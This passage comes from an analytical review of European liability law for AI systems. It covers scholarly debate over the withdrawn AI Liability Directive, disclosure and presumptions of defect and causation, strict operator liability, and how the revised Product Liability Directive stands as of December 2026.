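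In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter written mostly in spring 2021, Christiane Wendehorst paid much more attention than Wagner to harms that were peripheral to his argument. She distinguished safety risks from fundamental rights risks. Safety risks are chiefly death, injury and property damage, to which she added damage to data. Fundamental rights risks include discrimination, manipulation and humiliation.

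Wendehorst placed pure economic loss between safety risks and fundamental rights risks. Most legal systems compensate it outside a contract only if there is an additional element, such as fraud or other illegal conduct, which brings it closer to the fundamental rights group. The categories can overlap, as when a recruitment system that favours men discriminates against women and also costs them income. Liability law developed around safety risks, and Wendehorst thought it entirely inadequate for the other kinds.

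Wendehorst (2022) tested existing law on three scenarios in *AI liability in Europe*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It appeared shortly before the Commission published the AILD, so it discusses the options then under consideration rather than the AILD's articles.

The first scenario is a crash involving a self-driving car. In the vast majority of EU countries, the owner is strictly liable and the victim can claim directly from the insurer, so the victim is no worse off than after an ordinary crash. The remaining dispute is over whether owners or manufacturers should bear the cost of insurance.

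In the second, an autonomous lawnmower injures a child's feet, or a cleaning robot knocks someone down in a public place. If a human gardener or cleaner had done this, the victim could easily have shown negligence, and the employer might have been liable too. A robot cannot be liable, and many courts refuse to treat it like an employee, so the victim has to prove that the owner was careless or that the machine was defective.

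The third concerns a bank whose flawed credit-scoring system turns down a customer, who then has to sell a business for less than it is worth. Product liability does not cover the loss because it is purely economic. If the bank bought the system from a recognised company and used it properly, the bank may not be liable either, although it would have been liable if a clerk had made the same mistake. Wendehorst called this an "accountability gap" that lets companies "hide behind the AI".

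She then considered three ways to help accident victims:

- **Strict liability or compulsory insurance.** Most of the AI systems likely to injure people, such as vehicles and aircraft, already fall under strict liability, and Wendehorst wondered whether a new regime was worthwhile for lawnmowers, cleaning robots and very small drones.
- **Easier proof in product liability.** Courts could infer a defect from a clear malfunction, or from a refusal to disclose data. She suspected that many judges would do so anyway. A robot that suddenly knocks a person over looks defective, and she doubted that a court would ask the victim to analyse its code.
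- **A reversed burden of proof for fault.** Operators would have to prove that they had been careful. Businesses would then have a reason to document their compliance with the AI Act, but a private owner could end up liable for an accident after failing to prove that the lawnmower had received every update.

None of these would close the gap in the credit-scoring case. Even with a reversed burden of proof, the bank could escape liability by showing that it had chosen, monitored and maintained the system carefully. Wendehorst proposed attributing the system's malfunctions to the company deploying it, as the law attributes an employee's mistakes to an employer. The Expert Group had supported this idea in 2019, but she thought it was unlikely to be adopted.

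Under her proposal, the customer would not have to prove that the bank's management was careless, but would still have to show that the system had malfunctioned. Hacker considered that especially hard in scoring cases, so even this rule would probably need disclosure to work.

In her earlier chapter, Wendehorst also thought that a breach of the AI Act could justify shifting the burden of proof but should not create liability by itself. Her reason was that many of the Act's requirements, such as those on training data and record-keeping, are precautions, and breaking one does not necessarily mean that the system violates anyone's rights. Her approach is milder than the automatic liability that Bertolini and Episcopo wanted.

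Wendehorst also warned in the explainer that if the new regime added little to national law, people might have to ask whether another piece of legislation was needed at all. This is close to Wagner's conclusion. But she regretted the lack of a rule for losses like the bank customer's, which Wagner did not want to compensate too readily.

After the proposals appeared, a team chaired by Wendehorst prepared a response to the product liability text. The team welcomed developments in the proposal and made suggestions, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Provides Feedback on the European Commission’s Proposal* (2022).

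### Is disclosure unfair to defendants?

Under the AILD, only claimants could ask for disclosure. Kullas and Harta argued that this breached equality of arms, the principle that both sides in a trial should have comparable procedural opportunities. This principle is part of the right to a fair trial in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They had a good example in the rule that a defendant could avoid the presumption of causation by proving that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. The defendant usually does not know what the claimant has access to, and had no right to ask for disclosure.

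One reply is that the AILD was meant to correct an imbalance in the defendant's favour, and the two authors accepted that AI makes proof especially hard for claimants. The AILD could also easily have met their objection without weakening the claimant's rights, by letting defendants request evidence from the other side, as EU rules on competition damages and collective actions already do.

Their other legal objection would have been harder to fix by amendment. The Commission based the AILD on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the internal market. A measure must help remove obstacles to trade or noticeable distortions of competition, and Kullas and Harta doubted that evidence rules do either. A company can sell the same AI system in two countries whatever their rules on proof. Those rules may affect its profits but not its production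 costs, and Kullas and Harta read the Court of Justice's case law as concerned with production costs.

The Commission answered that some member states were already considering their own rules. EU law permits harmonisation before national laws diverge, if new trade barriers are likely. It is debatable whether different rules on proof would have created such barriers, and the Court of Justice never had to decide because the AILD never became law.

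Kullas and Harta had doubts about the EU's powers, but they found the presumption of causation appropriate. They also suggested considering disclosure for every AI system, as Hacker had.

### Does disclosure explain what happened?

Grozdanovski criticized the evidence rules from the claimant's side. He argued that both proposals focused on explaining how a company built and documented a system and whether it met the required standards, while victims also need to know why the system produced a particular output. A person hit by an autonomous car wants to know why it turned right instead of left, and proof that the manufacturer followed the standards does not explain the turn.

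Suppose a credit-scoring system learns to favour people who live in mostly white neighbourhoods. Disclosure might reveal that the provider kept poor records, and a court could treat this as a breach. But the link the system had learned between addresses and creditworthiness caused the discrimination, not the poor records.

Grozdanovski supported his argument with North American cases. In one, Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, and nurses had no power to override it. Patients went without food and missed treatments. The dispute was about the state's automatic reliance on the algorithm, and nobody discussed whether the software met technical standards. In the Loomis case, a man challenged a court's use of a risk score in sentencing because he could not check how the software had calculated it. These cases are imperfect guides to what accident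 victims need, since one concerned administrative law and the other a criminal sentence.

A defender of presumptions could reply that they exist to let a claimant win without a full explanation. Under the product liability proposal, a claimant could rely on an obvious malfunction or on Article 9(4), neither of which requires a breach of the AI Act. If Wendehorst is right that judges would infer a defect when a robot suddenly knocks someone over, the victim may not need to know which part of the software failed.

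This reply works less well for the AILD. If full disclosure showed that the company had followed the AI Act, the claimant would have had no breach under Article 4(2) to trigger the presumption, however bad the output. Grozdanovski wanted both claimants and defendants to have access to explanations of the output itself, for instance through experts who reverse-engineer the system. He included defendants because a company that buys a recruitment system may understand its decisions no better than the rejected applicant does. Reverse-engineering a system can be slow and expensive.

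### The dispute over strict liability for operators

Strict liability would avoid many of these problems. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, with force majeure (an extraordinary outside event) as the only defence. The Commission chose not to follow this proposal, but the AILD would have required it to reconsider the idea within five years of the deadline for national implementation. Wagner feared that Parliament would revive the proposal sooner, which he called "the worst of all possible outcomes".

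Based on his argument about control, Wagner thought that strict liability makes no sense for people who cannot prevent accidents by taking more care. He also thought that national law already imposes strict liability on especially dangerous activities such as driving. He listed Hacker and Spindler among those who disagreed.

The argument about control is strongest for the passenger in a driverless car. It is weaker for the bank in Hacker's example, which chose the software and could have told an employee to check the matches. Wagner would presumably answer that fault-based liability covers such choices, but Ms Smith would then have to prove the bank's fault. The AILD, which Wagner considered largely superfluous, was meant to make that easier.

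Wendehorst criticised Parliament's plan on narrower grounds. She thought strict liability could be justified where a system causes frequent or serious harm even without a defect or anyone's fault. Large cleaning robots in public spaces might qualify, but a small vacuum cleaner would not. The AI Act's high-risk list would be a poor guide to which systems qualify, because it includes many that are safe unless something is clearly wrong with them. She also objected that the plan covered some financial losses without requiring wrongdoing. A job applicant whom an AI system had correctly assessed as unsuitable could have claimed compensation for lost salary.

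The choice matters most when an accident has no identifiable culprit. Suppose a large cleaning robot knocks over a traveller in a station, and neither the logs nor the experts reveal a defect or any carelessness by the cleaning company. In France, where strict liability extends to objects in general, the traveller may still recover damages. In a country without such a rule, the traveller would probably bear the loss under Wagner's approach. Strict operator liability would make the cleaning company pay, even if it could have done nothing to prevent the accident.

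## The 2024 proposal for a software liability regulation, and what became law

Hacker disagreed with Wagner about strict liability but did not want it for every high-risk AI system. In the 2023 article, Hacker sorted these systems by what happens when they work perfectly. An autonomous car that works perfectly injures nobody, but a credit-scoring system that works perfectly still turns people down and leaves some of them worse off.

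### Who would face strict liability

Hacker called systems like the car "illegitimate-harm models" because they should not harm anyone when they work properly. Medical AI is in the same group. If such a system was high-risk, an injured person would have to prove only that they suffered damage and that the system caused it. The developer and any professional user would be liable even without a defect or a breach of duty, but they could still invoke force majeure or the victim's own carelessness.

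One reason for this was that strict liability makes companies consider how many risky systems they sell, as well as how safe each one is. It also spares courts a costly inquiry into technical standards that may not exist yet, and makes the companies that profit from a system bear its full cost. Hacker would cap the damages so that companies could insure against them.

Hacker calls credit scoring, recruitment and insurance pricing systems "legitimate-harm models". Strict liability would make their operators compensate everyone they had correctly rejected, which was also Wendehorst's objection to Parliament's plan. Hacker would instead have courts presume both the defect or breach and the causal link, and let the company rebut them. He thought this would make lengthy disclosure proceedings unnecessary. A job applicant who suspected discrimination, for example, could sue without first obtaining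 a disclosure order. To rebut the presumptions, the employer would have to produce its training data and fairness measurements and explain how they applied to that applicant. The presumptions would stand if the employer could not explain its system.

Hacker suggested a rough boundary between the groups. A system causes legitimate harm if a considerable share of its outputs, for example more than 20%, would harm people even if every prediction were perfect. The article applies this figure to illegitimate-harm models, apparently by mistake, since that would contradict its own definitions. A lender that correctly rejects 30 of 100 applicants exceeds that share, whereas none of a perfect car's outputs would harm anyone.

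Face recognition is harder to classify. Hacker puts some uses of it in the legitimate-harm group, because a correct match can justify an arrest. In the case of the bank that froze Ms Smith's account, the classification depends on what counts as an output. If every comparison between the robber's face and a customer's is an output, a perfect system harms almost nobody, and Ms Smith would benefit from strict liability. If only a match is an output, a perfect system harms the robber every time, and she would benefit only from rebuttable presumptions.

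The proposal made exceptions for some defendants. Small and medium-sized companies would face only the presumptions, perhaps for the first three years after launching a product. So would companies whose systems are not high-risk. Consumers would be liable only for fault. The exception for small companies is meant to protect innovation, but a pedestrian hit by a start-up's car needs the evidence as much as one hit by a large manufacturer's.

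Hacker would have strict liability cover pure economic loss only for prohibited systems and for high-risk systems that mainly cause financial harm. He acknowledged that this would affect none of the major high-risk categories, because most high-risk systems of that kind are legitimate-harm models.

If liability still depends on a defect, the company needs to know what it must disprove. Hacker would presume a system defective if it performed worse than a human, although the manufacturer could respond that using the system was still better than not having it. A system that outperformed humans could still be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

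He also wanted technical standards to replace some of the AI Act's vague terms with numbers. For example, courts might presume a recruitment tool accurate enough if it was right more than 80% of the time and scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that accounts for both false positives and false negatives. At exactly 80% accuracy, the tool would still misjudge 200 of every 1,000 applicants. The threshold would give developers certainty but make it harder for any of those 200 to show a breach of the accuracy rule.

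### The 2024 study for Parliament

Work on the AILD stopped while lawmakers finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission circulated a version that matched the Act's wording. By then, some members of Parliament and several governments doubted that the AILD was needed alongside the revised product liability rules. Hacker wrote a second impact assessment at the request of Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee.

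In *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, a study that Parliament published on 19 September 2024, Hacker found that the Commission had not fully explored its options and had cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, particularly for strict liability. According to *Tackling AI liability*, by the law firm Linklaters, the neglected options included a regulation instead of a directive, strict liability with capped damages, broader presumptions of negligence, and a complete but rebuttable reversal of the burden of proof.

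The European Commission had rejected strict liability in 2022, and the study asked lawmakers to reconsider it for certain systems. Strict liability would simplify compensation and make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause, but it might also discourage smaller companies from developing AI and encourage vexatious lawsuits, especially over non-material harm. The study discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, but MediaLaws, in *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*, criticized it for offering no way to balance the two. Hacker's 2023 distinction between the two kinds of harm is one possible way to do so.

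The study proposed extending the AILD from high-risk systems to a wider category of "high-impact" systems. As a summary on LexBlog explains, this would add:

- general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots
- autonomous vehicles and other transport systems that the AI Act largely leaves to older safety laws
- insurance applications beyond health and life insurance.

Hacker repeated the argument from his 2023 article that the AI Act overlooks some serious risks to individuals, but his position on general-purpose AI had changed somewhat. In the article, he wanted such models to face high-risk rules only when someone used them for a high-risk purpose, because one model might serve a thousand applications and only one of them might be high-risk. The study proposed applying the disclosure rules to general-purpose AI regardless of how it was used. It also proposed that courts presume that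 a provider's breach of the AI Act's safety rules for the most powerful models led to the harmful output. Those rules require providers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks. MediaLaws objected that providers cannot foresee every use of such a model, so they would need a clear code of practice to know what was expected of them.

Hacker proposed turning the AILD into a regulation on liability for all software. Ordinary software can be complex enough to make fault and causation hard to prove, and the revised product liability rules already cover it. Under his proposal, a victim would not have to establish whether the program that caused the harm counted as AI. For non-AI software, however, the court would presume causation only if the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove. Under the AILD, that difficulty depended on features such as autonomy and opacity, and MediaLaws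 pointed out that it was unclear how a court would assess it for a program with neither.

A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas each state must turn a directive into national law. Hacker expected a regulation to prevent differences between countries and make the rules clearer for companies. He had argued in 2023 that the split between a fault-based directive and a strict product liability directive was artificial. To prove a design defect, a claimant must show that the manufacturer should have chosen a different design, which amounts to proving a breach of duty. The claimant therefore needs the same help with evidence under either directive.

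A regulation that fully harmonised liability would be harder to defend politically because it would have to define fault, damage and causation, which the AILD had left to national law. Linklaters considered the study's proposals for full harmonisation and strict liability far-reaching and controversial because they would interfere deeply with national liability systems.

### Changes to disclosure and presumptions

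Several of the study's amendments came from the 2023 article: a lower disclosure threshold for claimants who do not compete with the defendant, evidence that non-experts can understand, and a presumption of causation when human oversight fails after the output. The study also repeated that the general fallibility of models should not be enough to rebut a presumption.

MediaLaws doubted that courts could easily tell competitors from other claimants, because a claimant might enter the defendant's market later. It suggested strict limits on reusing disclosed information or passing it to others.

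For damage caused by AI systems that the AI Act prohibits, Hacker also proposed either strict liability or presumptions of fault and causation that the defendant could not rebut. Such systems might be used despite the ban, and the Act itself provides only for fines. Companies that had broken the Act but then corrected the breach would be treated more leniently, because they could use the correction to rebut the presumption of causation. For example, if a provider trained a system on unrepresentative data but retrained it on better data before it misidentified anyone, the earlier breach would be a poor explanation for a later mistake.

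A further proposal concerned claims between the liable companies after one of them had paid the victim. One option was to presume that each liable company bears an equal share. If three companies were liable for a loss of €90,000 and the one that deployed the system paid all of it, it could recover €30,000 from each of the other two. Another option was to ban contract terms that deprive companies further down the supply chain of this right. Small companies that buy AI from much larger ones would benefit most, because they can rarely negotiate such terms.

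### The withdrawal of the AILD

Despite the study, France, Italy and Denmark were among the member states that repeated their objections in the Council's working group on 11 November 2024, according to press reports cited by MediaLaws. Their concerns included the proposal's complexity for victims, and there was some discussion of withdrawing it. Hungary, which chaired the Council at the time, had circulated possible amendments in October, including a lower threshold for applying the presumption.

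In a debate on 5 December 2024, members of Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee disagreed about the need for harmonised rules. The committee held a hearing about the study on 30 January 2025. In February the European Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the AILD, saying it foresaw no agreement and would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

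Many members of Parliament criticised the decision, as Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*. Axel Voss, the German member responsible for the file, still planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, with votes to follow in early 2026. But in May the Internal Market Committee called the AILD premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

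Bertolini's study calling for a single, strictly liable operator appeared in July 2025, after the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AILD but before it formally did so. According to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025), Bertolini criticised the withdrawal because it would probably lead to different rules in different countries, but considered the original AILD worse than no legislation. Bertolini wanted the Commission instead to keep the proposal and rewrite it around strict liability.

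Bertolini did not think the revised product liability rules were sufficient either. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the study, *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, neither directive dealt fully with the risks particular to these systems. Bertolini and Hacker set different limits on strict liability. Hacker would let the victim sue either the developer or the professional user, while Bertolini would hold a single operator liable, which makes it easier to choose a defendant. A rule for all high-risk systems would also cover credit scoring, where lawmakers would need some other way to avoid compensating people whom a bank had correctly turned down.

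### What the revised Product Liability Directive requires

The surviving rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the revised Product Liability Directive (revised PLD), which lawmakers adopted on 23 October 2024. Articles 8 and 9 of the 2022 proposal became Articles 9 and 10. They keep the plausibility test, the protection for trade secrets and the presumptions of defect and causation, with some changes that matter to the scholars' arguments.

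| | What Hacker and Wagner wanted | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trial disclosure | Hacker: available throughout the EU | National law decides (Article 9(7)) |
| Understandable format | Hacker: a form that an average claimant's lawyer can understand | The court can order this if the cost and effort are proportionate (Article 9(6)) |
| Evidence that must be compiled | Hacker: anything the defendant is legally required to have, even if it must create it | New documents, but only ones compiled from evidence the defendant has (Recital 42) |
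| Complex cases | Wagner: delete the presumption | Kept, but without the condition that the product "contributed" to the damage (Article 10(4)) |
| Harms covered | Both: business property; Hacker: also pure economic loss, at least for high-risk systems | Neither (Article 6) |

Under Article 9(2) of the final text, a defendant that shows why it needs evidence to counter the claim can also obtain disclosure from the claimant. Kullas and Harta had criticised the AILD for giving only claimants a right to disclosure.

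Hacker's clearest success was his proposal on the format of disclosed evidence, although the judge decides whether to order that format. The European Union did not adopt his lower threshold for disclosure, and the recitals on the burden of proof do not include a warning like his that machine learning is generally fallible. Nor did the EU adopt his idea of an EU-wide fund for people injured by defects that nobody could have discovered. Member states may use or create national compensation schemes when no company can be held liable.

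Articles 9 and 10 refer only to "relevant evidence" and do not name logs, technical documentation or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its outputs). A claimant could ask for any of these but would have to persuade the judge that disclosure was necessary and proportionate. That would probably be easiest for a log of the accident and hardest for the weights, which are valuable trade secrets and mean little without an expert to test the model.

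Recital 46 keeps the presumption of defect for products that lack a legally required logging function. It does not address cases where the product recorded the accident but the company later deleted the file. Article 9 still covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, a gap that Hacker's amendment would have closed.

Article 9 also does not cover disclosure by third parties, which the European Union left to national law. If the pedestrian hit by a delivery robot sues the manufacturer, but only the retailer has the steering data, she cannot use Article 9 to get it. The AILD's disclosure rule would have covered companies outside the lawsuit, but only if the robot was a high-risk system.

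### How likely is likely?

In complex cases, the claimant now has to show only that the disputed defect or causal link is likely. This is close to Wagner's view that the provision had to mean a lower standard of proof. Under Recital 48, machine learning is one source of complexity.

The directive does not define "likely". If it means a probability above 50%, which is already the ordinary standard in countries such as Ireland, the benefit there depends on how courts treat cases where both the defect and the causal link are disputed.

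Suppose a court puts the chance that a robot was defective at 60%. If it was defective, there is a 60% chance that the defect caused the pedestrian's fall. The chance that a defect caused her fall is therefore:

0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

If the court asks whether the robot was probably defective, and then whether such a defect would probably have caused the fall, it presumes both the defect and the causal link, and she wins unless the manufacturer rebuts one of these presumptions. If it asks only whether a defect probably caused the fall, she loses. The recital describes the two difficulties separately, which fits the first approach. But a manufacturer would surely object to paying for an accident that was probably not caused by a defect in its product.

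### The position in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. As of 5 December, therefore, no court can have decided a claim under the new rules. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products, so both sets of rules will apply for years.

Software complicates the division because the European Union treats a product as newly made available when an update or the system's continued learning substantially modifies it. A robot sold in 2025 might therefore come under the new rules after a major update in 2027, though minor updates would not have this effect.

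If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The national court must interpret its existing law in line with the directive as far as it can, but that law may contain no rule that the court can read as a presumption of defect. A regulation of the kind Hacker proposed would have avoided this problem.

Once the rules are in place, a country cannot make them stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it. It can still change other parts of its liability law, for example by introducing strict liability for operators or adopting the AILD's presumption of causation for fault-based claims. Without such a law, Ms Smith has to rely on her country's ordinary rules of proof against both the bank and the developer.

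The AI Act's timetable also affects what evidence will exist. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those on logging and documentation. While these duties do not apply to a system, its provider can leave out a log without breaking the Act, and a claimant cannot use the missing log to have the court presume a defect unless another law required it. The provider may also have no technical documentation to disclose. The claimant would have to show an obvious malfunction or another safety breach, or argue that the case is complex enough for Article 10(4).
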